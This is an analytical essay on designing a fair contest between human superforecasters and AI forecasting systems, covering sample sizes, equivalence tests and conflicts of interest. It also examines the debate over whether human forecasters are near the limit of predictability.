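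3. Both sides answer the same questions, with access to the same news, and their forecasts lock at the same moment. Adjusting for difficulty afterwards is a poor substitute. Harford contrasts a question about whether Scotland will declare independence within weeks with one about whether Vladimir Putin will be Russia's president at the end of 2030.
4. Neither side sees the other's forecasts before the question closes. People on Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. A model that forecast the same question later could copy them, which is why Paleka and colleagues call such comparisons circular.
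5. The humans work as a team that can discuss questions, update its forecasts and use AI. If they can't, a human defeat may only show that they were badly organized.
6. The market price competes as a third forecaster wherever one exists. If both sides copied the price, they would tie, and the tie would reveal nothing about their judgment.
7. The organizers combine and adjust both sides' forecasts with the same formulas. Adjusting only the bot's forecasts was enough to turn FiveThirtyNine's narrow loss into a narrow win.
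8. The organizers state in advance how large a lead counts as superiority and how small a difference counts as equality. Without these limits, a claimant can describe almost any close result as parity.
9. The organizers publish every forecast once the questions have closed. Dominus could work out how a price-copier would score on ForecastBench only because the benchmark's code and more than 400,000 resolved market forecasts were public.

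Updating matters because good forecasters can distinguish themselves by how they react to news. Good Judgment gives an example from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank's collapse caused futures prices to shift sharply towards an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company picked this example itself, but a contest with one forecast per question could not detect such a difference.

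Letting the humans use AI is more debatable, because the contest would then measure what people add to AI instead of comparing people with machines. That measurement is more useful to a buyer, who could hire people with AI tools. Good Judgment has long argued for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". A second human team without AI could test Khoja's prediction, but the organizers would struggle to enforce the ban.

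Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, because each can mislead on its own. Suppose 100 cardinals could become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, since one in five of the front-runners won instead of one in ten. But the second set of forecasts is more useful and has a better average Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

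### How many questions

FutureEval's spring 2026 result gives an idea of how many questions the contest would need. The Pros led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, and Wilson gives a 95% interval of about 3.6 points either side. With 99 questions, that is 1.98 standard errors, so the standard error was about 1.82 points. Multiplying it by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points for the difference on a single question.

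To have an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of d points at the usual 5% significance level, a contest needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

questions, where s is the standard deviation. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 raises the chance of reaching it from 50% to 80%. For an edge of one point, n is about 2,600. For two points it is about 650, and for five points about 100. The spring contest was therefore likely to detect a lead only if it was about five points or more. Likewise, the bots' gain of one point between spring and summer was far too small to detect, with a p-value of 0.784, as Wilson reported.

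With 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, Metaculus would need almost nine years to collect 2,600. Even if the Pros answered every question the bots did, it would take about three years, and the original systems would be obsolete by then. A convincing contest therefore needs many more questions in a shorter period.

Even 2,600 may be too few, because the standard deviation varies. In the April–June 2025 season, the interval was ±8.6 points on 93 questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 42. With that much variation, detecting a one-point edge would take almost 14,000 questions. The standard deviation has probably fallen because the bots' forecasts are now closer to the Pros', but it could rise again with different questions or a different human team.

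Comparisons with the market need similar numbers of predictions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that if an AI system's true advantage over the market were 0.008 Brier points, a test would need about 2,200 predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the advantage were 0.003 points, the test would need about 15,500.

These calculations assume that the questions are unrelated. An election or a pandemic can affect hundreds of answers, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. They add that both the forecast dates and the resolution dates must vary. Forecasts made in September 2024 about 2025 and 2026 would all depend on the same presidential election.

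Writing thousands of questions is no longer a serious obstacle. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of their AI-generated questions were clear and verifiable, a higher rate than on Metaculus, and that their system resolved about 95% correctly. But the remaining errors would matter in a close contest. If 5% of answers are wrong at random, events with a true chance of 99% will be recorded as Yes only about 94% of the time, so a forecaster who says 94% will score better on average than one who gives the true 99%. People should therefore check the answers, especially where a confident forecast appears to have failed.

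### Testing for equality

Ordinary significance tests treat two forecasters as equal unless the data show otherwise, so Wilson warned that the close spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

An equivalence test assumes that a meaningful difference exists unless the data rule it out. The organizers first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say three points. They then test whether the data rule out a human lead of three points or more, and whether they rule out an AI lead that large. The organizers can claim equality only if both tests succeed, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at one end.

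The 90% interval for the spring result runs from about −4.3 to +1.8. It would pass with a margin of five points and fail with a margin of three. Nobody chose a margin beforehand, so choosing five now would prove little. With a three-point margin, if the two teams were exactly equal and the standard deviation stayed at 18, an 80% chance of passing would require about 310 questions and a 90% chance about 390. If the Pros were one point better, an 80% chance would require about 510.

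The margin should reflect what matters to the people who will use the forecasts. On ForecastBench, the pace of AI progress is a rough guide. In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the superforecasters' lead of 0.017 Brier points represented about one year of progress, so a margin of 0.004 would treat systems about three months apart as equal. ForecastBench's current human data can't establish equality within that margin on market questions. The standard error of the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on those questions is about 0.012, so the 90% interval extends almost 0.02 either side, which is more than a year of progress.

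A claim of superiority can also use a margin. If the organizers decide that "superhuman" requires a lead of at least three points, the whole 95% interval must lie above three, and the number of questions needed depends on how far the true lead exceeds that margin. A system with a true lead of five points would need about 650 questions, the same number needed to detect a two-point lead with no margin.

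### How the existing tests compare

None of the main tests follows all the rules. The table leaves out the publication of forecasts, which is a matter of degree.

| Requirement | FiveThirtyNine | AIA Forecaster | ForecastBench | FutureEval | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved questions | No | Only in a small live check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions chosen by an outsider | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
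| Same questions, time and information | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Forecasts hidden from the other side | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Strong human team | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Market price as an opponent | No | On separate questions | Yes | No | No |
| Same aggregation and adjustment | No | Adjustment only | No | Yes | No teams |
| Margin stated beforehand | No | No | No | No | No |
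| Questions shared with the humans | 177 | 498 | None with current AI systems | 99 in spring 2026 | About 50 |

FutureEval comes closest to a convincing demonstration. Metaculus could state a margin at no cost and record market prices cheaply, but it would have to pay the Pros to answer more questions. ForecastBench could come close too if its next superforecaster round includes current AI systems.

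### Cost and conflicts of interest

Human time would be the main expense. If ten people each spent half an hour on each of 2,600 questions at $100 an hour, they would work 13,000 hours and cost $1.3 million, more than seven times the $175,000 that Metaculus offers in bot prizes each year. At the same rate, an equivalence test with 310 questions would cost about $155,000. FutureSearch's system cost $8 to run on Alexander's question about colds, so running an AI on all 2,600 questions at that price would cost about $21,000.

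Nearly everyone with the necessary expertise has an interest in the result. Good Judgment sells human forecasts. FutureSearch, Preseen and other start-ups sell AI forecasts, and the large AI laboratories benefit from evidence that their models are capable. Metaculus runs the contests and pays the Pros, so it gains from public interest in both. The Forecasting Research Institute is a more neutral host, but its president is Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters. The institute still published the parity claim that Good Judgment disputed.

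The best safeguard is to divide the work. Good Judgment could choose the human team and the AI developers could choose their systems, while a group with no commercial stake held the forecasts, resolved the questions and analyzed the results. All three would sign the analysis plan before the first question opened. Academic groups already do some of this work. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which shows expert, Metaculus and AI forecasts side by side and includes the reasoning behind forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The forecasts differ in date and coverage, so the page isn't a fair contest, but it shows that competing companies will submit forecasts to an outside group.

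Good Judgment has invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft to a contest. Hatch proposed that all sides have the same questions, start time, access to information and scoring rules, with "enough questions to matter". Hatch described the response as "crickets", and no laboratory had publicly accepted by early December 2026. In *Not So Fast*, the company added that decision-makers should nominate the topics and that forecasters should update their forecasts on a public dashboard. The dashboard would have to hide each side's forecasts from the other until the questions closed.

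The invitation doesn't specify who would write or resolve the questions, or what margin would count as a win. It is also aimed mainly at the large laboratories, although some of the strongest forecasting systems come from start-ups such as Cassi and Preseen. An invitation to those companies, with an outside referee, would be harder to ignore, because forecasting is their business and they would gain more from a win.

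### Kinds of question that need their own tests

Even a well-run contest on ordinary questions would leave out much of what decision-makers want to know. After talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander concluded that the next task was to find out how much less accurate AI systems are on other kinds of question.

FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already answer conditional questions, such as how the crime rate would change if a city cut its police budget. But when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. A new benchmark should provide a better measure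 within a few months.

Most conditional questions can't be scored if the condition fails, so a test has to include many more questions than it can score. If each condition has a 25% chance, organizers must ask about 10,400 questions to score 2,600. A decision-maker also needs to know the difference between what happens with a policy and what happens without it, and scoring can't test that directly because only one of the two ever happens.

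A good conditional forecast can also mislead readers about cause and effect. Alexander imagines asking in 2025 whether the economy would be worse in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 midterms. The answer could be yes only because a weak economy would help the Democrats win and might then persist. AI systems could try to separate these effects by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for a machine.

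Nobody can rerun the real economy to check the result, so the institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game similar to Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to measure the effect. Alexander argues that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions may be similar in the game and in the real world. That is a big assumption, because the game, unlike politics, has fixed rules that a model can learn.

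A contest on AI progress should also compare both sides with a simple extrapolation of past progress, because if people and AI systems share the same bias, they could tie while both being badly wrong. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Alexander counts this among the forecasts that underestimated AI. One such miss is weak evidence of a problem, but Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts disagree that anything is wrong.

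Long-range questions are the hardest to test, since the answers may take decades. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argued that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for them, so matching superforecasters on three-month questions wouldn't show that an AI can forecast events in 2040. One shortcut is to score an AI's forecasts on unresolved questions against the human crowd's current forecast, as ForecastBench has done. But Paleka and colleagues point out that a system could get a perfect score by looking up the crowd's forecast. Such a test also couldn't show that an AI was better than the crowd.

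Another approach is to look for earlier events that should change a long-range forecast. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a method called conditional trees. Researchers interviewed 24 people about the risks of advanced AI and turned their views into linked questions. Forecasters can be scored on the early events within a few years. But the claim that those events make the distant outcome more likely is also a forecast, and it will take as long to check as the long-range one.

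## Whether humans are near the limit of predictability

Even a perfect contest would show who forecasts better today, but it wouldn't show how much forecasts could improve. If the best humans already predict nearly as well as the available information allows, AI systems will catch up with them and then stop improving. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted roughly this in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay argues more broadly that AI will change society gradually over decades, as electricity did.

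### The prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They thought this would hold particularly for teams of humans, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

Their reasoning starts from chess, where people calculate so slowly that machines can far outperform them. They think few real-world tasks are like that. Many tasks involve events that are partly random, which creates an "irreducible error" that no forecaster can avoid, and they believe that human performance "is essentially near that limit". They give forecasting and persuasion as two examples. They admit that their prediction is imprecise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

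They gave no estimate of where the limit lies. Their scepticism predates the 2026 results on ForecastBench and FutureEval. According to the Carnegie Endowment's notes on a podcast interview, Kapoor's doctoral research was about AI's limited ability to predict social outcomes, and the two found major methodological flaws in research on predicting civil wars. They restated their general thesis in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

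### What "irreducible" means

The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where p is the true probability of an event and f is the forecast. The forecaster can reduce only the second term. Suppose a government has a 70% chance of surviving a confidence vote and a forecaster says 60%. The expected score is 0.21 + 0.01, or 0.22. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and have an expected score of 0.21, less than 5% better.

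That small gain in score could still be worth a lot of money. If a market priced the government's survival at 60 cents, the perfect forecaster could expect a return of 17%. Over many such questions, the same advantage would produce an average lead of only about 2.2 head-to-head points, and FutureEval would need about two years of shared questions to detect it.

The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that, based on polls, each of 100 candidates has a 70% chance of winning. If turnout data then show that half of them have a 90% chance and the other half 50%, the irreducible error falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25.

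Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that some uncertainty comes from missing information. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with the risk of nuclear war, which they think further observation is relatively unlikely to resolve. Their critics at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, reply that someone with complete foreknowledge would also give nuclear war a probability of either 0% or 100%. That is true, but no real forecaster has complete foreknowledge, so whether humans are near the limit of predictability depends on how much useful information exists that people haven't found or understood.

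Humans may be well short of the limit of predictability. De Neufville argues that people often rely on judgment because the proper analysis would take them too long, whereas an AI system can do the analysis. Preseen's system, for example, monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, consider human slowness irrelevant in most fields. An experiment could help settle the disagreement by giving a human team a month per question and an AI system an hour. If the humans matched the AI, its advantage would be speed. If the AI still won, the humans were probably missing something that more time couldn't fix.

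In *Why prediction is pointless*, Collins (2016) recounts a similar distinction that Tetlock draws between two kinds of sceptic. Some think the world itself is unpredictable, while others think the human mind is bad at finding the patterns that exist, and only the first limit would also apply to machines.

### Signs of avoidable error

Nobody can observe the true chance of a one-off event, so a Brier score alone doesn't show how much of the error was avoidable. But disagreement between forecasters sets a minimum for the avoidable error. If two people give the same event different probabilities, at least one is wrong, and their average avoidable error is at least the square of half the difference. The AI Futures Project notes that a quarter of Metaculus forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. For one forecaster at 16%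 and another at 40%, the minimum is 0.12², or 0.0144, whatever the true chance is.

Individual forecasters can improve, but the crowd's median might still be close to the truth. A better test for a crowd is whether adding another forecast makes it more accurate. Mixing in less accurate AI forecasts improved both the human crowd's forecasts in Halawi and colleagues' study and the market's in Alur and colleagues' study, so neither was quite at the limit of predictability. However, the crowd's Brier score improved by only 0.003.

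How far ahead people can forecast also varies with skill. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were at 80. An estimate of the limit based on ordinary participants would therefore have been too low by a factor of five.

Skill helps more with some subjects than others. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyzed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage at shorter range. Border changes might be close to random, or the specialists might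 have lacked the right theory, and a lack of human skill is consistent with either explanation.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group, whose members include Scott Alexander, expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. It accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level.

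The group argues mainly from history that people keep mistaking the best performance so far for the best possible. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and superforecaster teams without tools in 2020. The group also argues that evolution on the African savanna didn't select for good Brier scores, so it would be a strange coincidence if humans had reached the maximum.

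A reader objected that athletes also keep breaking records, but by shrinking margins. People approaching a limit would still set new records, so the history shows only that earlier guesses about the limit would have been too low. To show that much room remains, the group would need evidence that recent improvements were as large as earlier ones, and it offers none.

The evolutionary argument has a similar gap. Humans could be near the limit without any coincidence if most of the useful information is easy to find. Adults are near the limit of skill at tic-tac-toe because the game is simple, not because evolution selected for it. Forecasting is harder, but the easy steps, such as checking the base rate and reading the news, might still provide most of the available accuracy.

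The group concedes much of this in a footnote, writing that the limits of forecasting "could be anywhere (including exactly where we are now)". Its objection, a fair one, is that Narayanan and Kapoor gave little evidence either way. The group never cites the Center for AI Safety's 2024 claim about FiveThirtyNine, so the failure of that claim doesn't weaken its reply.

### Evidence from football and films

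The best evidence for a nearby limit predates language models. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting and prediction markets with very simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

For football, the crudest model gave the home team a 58% chance in every game. A slightly better one also used each team's record over its last 16 games. For films, the crudest model predicted the same average revenue for every film, and the better one used the number of screens and the number of web searches for the film. The researchers measured the root mean squared error, which for probabilities is the square root of the Brier score.

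| Prediction | Crudest model | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final points difference | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Football, chance of a home win | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, logarithm of opening revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The market's error was 3% smaller than the simple model's for football scores and 6% smaller for films. Even a poll of people recruited online and paid three cents per prediction, right or wrong, scored 0.47 on home wins.

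Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, used it to argue against Alexander's July essay. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (Reeves, 2026) compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. A simple rule might give the stronger team a 60% chance of winning, and Reeves thinks even a superintelligence couldn't do much better, though he allows in a footnote that a true superintelligence might. He expects AI forecasters to become at most slightly superhuman in the next couple of years.

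Alexander (2026) replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is designed to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a sport whose winner was obvious. Alexander also pointed out that the market improved on the simple football model by half as much as the simple model improved on the crudest one. These improvements were 0.4 and 0.8 points on the scoreboard, not percentage points as the essay says, but the error doesn't affect the comparison.

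Goel and colleagues had anticipated the objection about sport. They repeated the analysis on games between a winning team and a losing team, and the markets still had only a small advantage. But a team needed only nine wins in its last 16 games to count as a winning team, and only nine losses to count as a losing team. When a 9–7 team visits a 7–9 team, their simple model gives the home side a 52% chance of winning. The test therefore included some games that were close to coin flips, and it doesn't show what happens when one side is much stronger.

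The films are better evidence for Reeves's position, because nobody designs a film's revenue to be unpredictable. Alexander thought a 6% improvement on a logarithmic scale sounded "pretty good". In dollars, however, the improvement was small, from a typical error of a factor of 1.99 for the simple model to 1.92 for the market.

Still, two methods can perform about equally well even if neither is close to the limit. The film market and the simple model might have lacked the same information, such as how much audiences at early screenings enjoyed the film. The researchers mentioned that more sophisticated models used budgets, genres and actors. In a short summary of the study, Goel (2010) also allowed that markets might have a larger advantage in other fields.

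Skill makes a larger difference on ForecastBench. In 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public's had a score of 0.121. These scores correspond to errors of 0.31 and 0.35, so the superforecasters' error was 11% smaller. That is nearly twice the market's advantage on films, which was measured against a two-variable formula rather than the median of a human crowd.

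Alexander makes a related argument from Metaculus, where the Pros' Brier score is about 0.13 better than answering 50% every time. The football markets beat that baseline by only about 0.04, so the football result can't serve as a limit for geopolitics. The comparison doesn't measure how much forecasts could still improve, though, because many Metaculus questions are easy and even a simple forecaster would beat 50% on them.

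Parts of geopolitics also resemble sport. A general planning a surprise attack tries to make it hard to predict, and political parties adjust their policies to stay competitive, which keeps elections close. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that AI will intensify such contests, since each side will use it against the other's AI. Better forecasting could make some events less predictable, because people can change a plan once they learn it is obvious.

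The political scientist Robert Jervis was doubtful about prediction because actions in a complex system have so many indirect effects. Tetlock and two colleagues answered that this still left "pockets of predictability", according to *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*. The limit of predictability probably varies a good deal between kinds of question, so a single average could hide large gains in some of them.

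### Alexander's three analogies

Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans and a 30% chance that it will level off at or slightly above them. To estimate how much room there is for improvement, Alexander uses a rough scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, the Pros about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Samotsvety, the best human team, scores between 40 and 50. Alexander then asks how far AI would get if its eventual lead over humans matched one of three earlier advances.

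- If it matched the market's lead over simple models in the 2010 study, AI would reach 56.
- If it matched Samotsvety's lead over ordinary superforecasters, AI would reach 65.
- If top human forecasters were as far from perfect as top human chess players, AI would reach about 85. Chess programs can now beat the best humans after giving up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three.

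Alexander illustrates these scores with a market at 50% on an event that later happens. The three AIs would give the event average probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62%.

Even these modest-sounding numbers imply large disagreements with the market. Suppose a well-calibrated AI forecasts 64% on half of the markets priced at 50% and 36% on the other half. Events it forecasts at 64% happen 64% of the time, and those it forecasts at 36% happen 36% of the time, so its average forecast for the events that happen is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%. An AI that averages 54% in Alexander's example would typically disagree with the market by 14 percentage points.

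| Analogy | Average forecast if the event happens | Typical distance from the market's 50% | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and simple models | 54% | 14 points | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety and superforecasters | 56% | 17 points | 0.22 |
| Chess | 62% | 24 points | 0.19 |

Even on the lowest estimate, the AI could pay 50 cents for shares worth 64 cents, an expected return of 28% before fees, until its own bets moved the price. Such an advantage would also be fairly easy to detect, since a test on about 370 unrelated questions with the market at 50% would have an 80% chance of finding it.

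The estimates are weak. Alexander admits that some of the inputs are "napkin-math" and that they relied increasingly on AI. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own track record page, which Alexander describes as something of an advertisement. One reviewer suggested that 40 was more realistic. Samotsvety's lead over the Pros would then be 5 points instead of 15, and the second analogy would give 45 instead of 65.

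The chess estimate would fall too, because Alexander treats three pawns as equal to three times Samotsvety's lead over the Pros. If that lead is 5 points, adding three times as much to a score of 40 gives 55, not 85. Even with the original numbers, the result depends on the starting score. Adding 45 points to the Pros' score gives 80, while adding them to Samotsvety's gives 95.

A more serious problem with the chess analogy is that chess involves no luck. Both players can see the whole board and there are no dice, so the gap between a champion and a perfect player is entirely due to skill. In forecasting, luck accounts for part of the gap to a perfect score, and the analogy is supposed to estimate how large that part is. Alexander is right that chess shows how far the best humans can be from the best possible performance, but it can't show that they are that far from it in forecasting.

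The first analogy is the most cautious, and the gain it implies is plausible. That gain can be expressed as a ForecastBench score without using Alexander's scale. In March 2026 the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086, and reducing the root mean squared error by 3% to 6% would lower that to between 0.081 and 0.076. At the pace that Bastani and colleagues estimated in January 2026, AI would improve by that much in four to seven months. But all three analogies assume that AI's gain will match an earlier gain, so they illustrate how much various amounts of progress would be worth without showing which amount is possible.

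### What failure, parity and a lead would each imply

The failure of the FiveThirtyNine claim is almost no evidence about whether humans are near the limit of predictability. The bot was a simple program built on a 2024 model, and it would have lost to the crowd whether humans were near the limit or far below it. The flawed civil-war studies are no better evidence, because their methods could have failed even if a good method would succeed.

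Both sides expect AI to reach parity with human forecasters at some point. If AI improves steadily, it must reach the human level before surpassing it, and it will stay at that level if humans are near the limit. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar point when it announced parity in July 2026, describing the superforecaster median as "a human reference point" that AI might exceed. The announcement therefore gave anyone who already agreed with Alexander's 70% little reason to change their mind.

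A long plateau would be more informative. If a two-year plateau is 80% likely when humans are near the limit and 20% likely when they aren't, seeing one should lower Alexander's 70% to about 37%. These likelihoods are illustrative, but they show that even a clear plateau wouldn't settle the question for someone who started out fairly confident.

In July, Astral Codex Ten predicted that the answer would start to become clear within a year and should be decisive after two. Alexander estimated that bots were improving by 0.9 points a month on the Metaculus scale. At that rate, the best AI would rise from 31 in July 2026 to about 42 a year later and 53 in July 2028. It would then be ahead of even Samotsvety's own claimed score of 50, while a limit near the human level would have stopped it at around 35 or 40. Two years should be enough to tell these outcomes apart if the scale is reliable, but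 not to tell whether AI would level off at 56 or continue to 85.

A plateau could also have other causes. An AI that relies on market prices, as GPT-4.5 did, will stop near the market's accuracy even if much better forecasts are possible. Technical problems could also hold an AI back. De Neufville reports that forecasting agents can't always read web pages that people can, and takes such fixable flaws as a sign that the agents aren't close to their ceiling. They may have room to improve, but that doesn't show that they could become more accurate than the best humans.

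The combination test would help rule out some of these explanations. Suppose several AI systems, built in different ways and without access to human forecasts, all stopped improving at human-level accuracy. If averaging their forecasts with those of a strong human team did not improve accuracy, the systems and the team had probably used most of the information available to either. If the average was clearly more accurate than both, neither had reached the limit of predictability.

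A lasting AI lead on equal terms would be the clearest result, because it would show that the humans had been making avoidable errors. Forecasts of AI progress may already be an example of such errors. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of developments. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

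This suggests that superforecasters could have done better with information that was already available. But many of these forecasts depended on the same question of how fast AI would advance. When progress is fast, people who always predict fast progress look skilled even if they aren't.

Alexander regards forecasting as a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider views. If AI stops at the human level in forecasting, it might also stop there in research and persuasion. Reeves expects Narayanan and Kapoor to be nearly right about forecasting but disagrees that it is a good test of their wider views. AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, and nobody would conclude from this that AI is unimportant. Reeves expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things.

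Reeves is right that a limit caused by randomness in world events wouldn't apply to mathematics or programming. A plateau in forecasting would therefore give only modest support to the idea of AI as a normal technology. A large AI lead over human forecasters would be stronger evidence against that idea, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves chose forecasting as a field where they were confident AI wouldn't gain such a lead.

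### What "meaningfully" has to mean

As it stands, the prediction could be defended after almost any result. If AI won by a small margin, supporters of the prediction could say that the margin wasn't meaningful, and critics could disagree. Goel and colleagues wrote that it is difficult to decide what counts as a substantive improvement. They thought that differences of a few percent were unlikely to matter in politics, policy or business, but could matter in betting and high-frequency trading. By that standard, Alexander's lowest estimate might not count as meaningful, although it would allow a 28% return on a bet.

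One natural yardstick is the 0.025-point gap in Brier score between superforecasters and the public in 2024, which people who pay for superforecasters evidently consider meaningful. But if 0.080 of the superforecasters' 0.096 score were irreducible, even a perfect forecaster could lead them by only 0.016, and requiring a lead of 0.025 would make the prediction true by arithmetic. Nearly settled questions leave even less room for improvement, so a fair test would have to use questions whose outcomes were seriously in doubt.

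The human side also needs a definition. The prediction is strongest for teams with "simple automated tools". According to Hatch, no AI system has yet faced a full superforecaster team in a proper contest. If the tools include the best AI forecaster, the team can copy its answers and never fall far behind, so the prediction can hardly fail. "Simple" tools should therefore include search engines, spreadsheets and formulas for combining forecasts, but not language models.

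Poor calibration is easier to deal with, since the organizers could apply the same correction to both sides' forecasts. If the AI's lead then disappeared, that lead would have come from the kind of minor weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor were inclined to excuse.

Testing whether an AI system can lead a strong human team by 0.01 Brier points on geopolitical questions with market probabilities near 50% would separate the two sides reasonably well. Narayanan and Kapoor could predict that no system will do so before July 2028. Alexander's lowest estimate implies that AI will eventually lead forecasters of roughly that standard by about 0.02. If the true lead were 0.02, a contest would need about 1,500 unrelated questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the lead was above 0.01.
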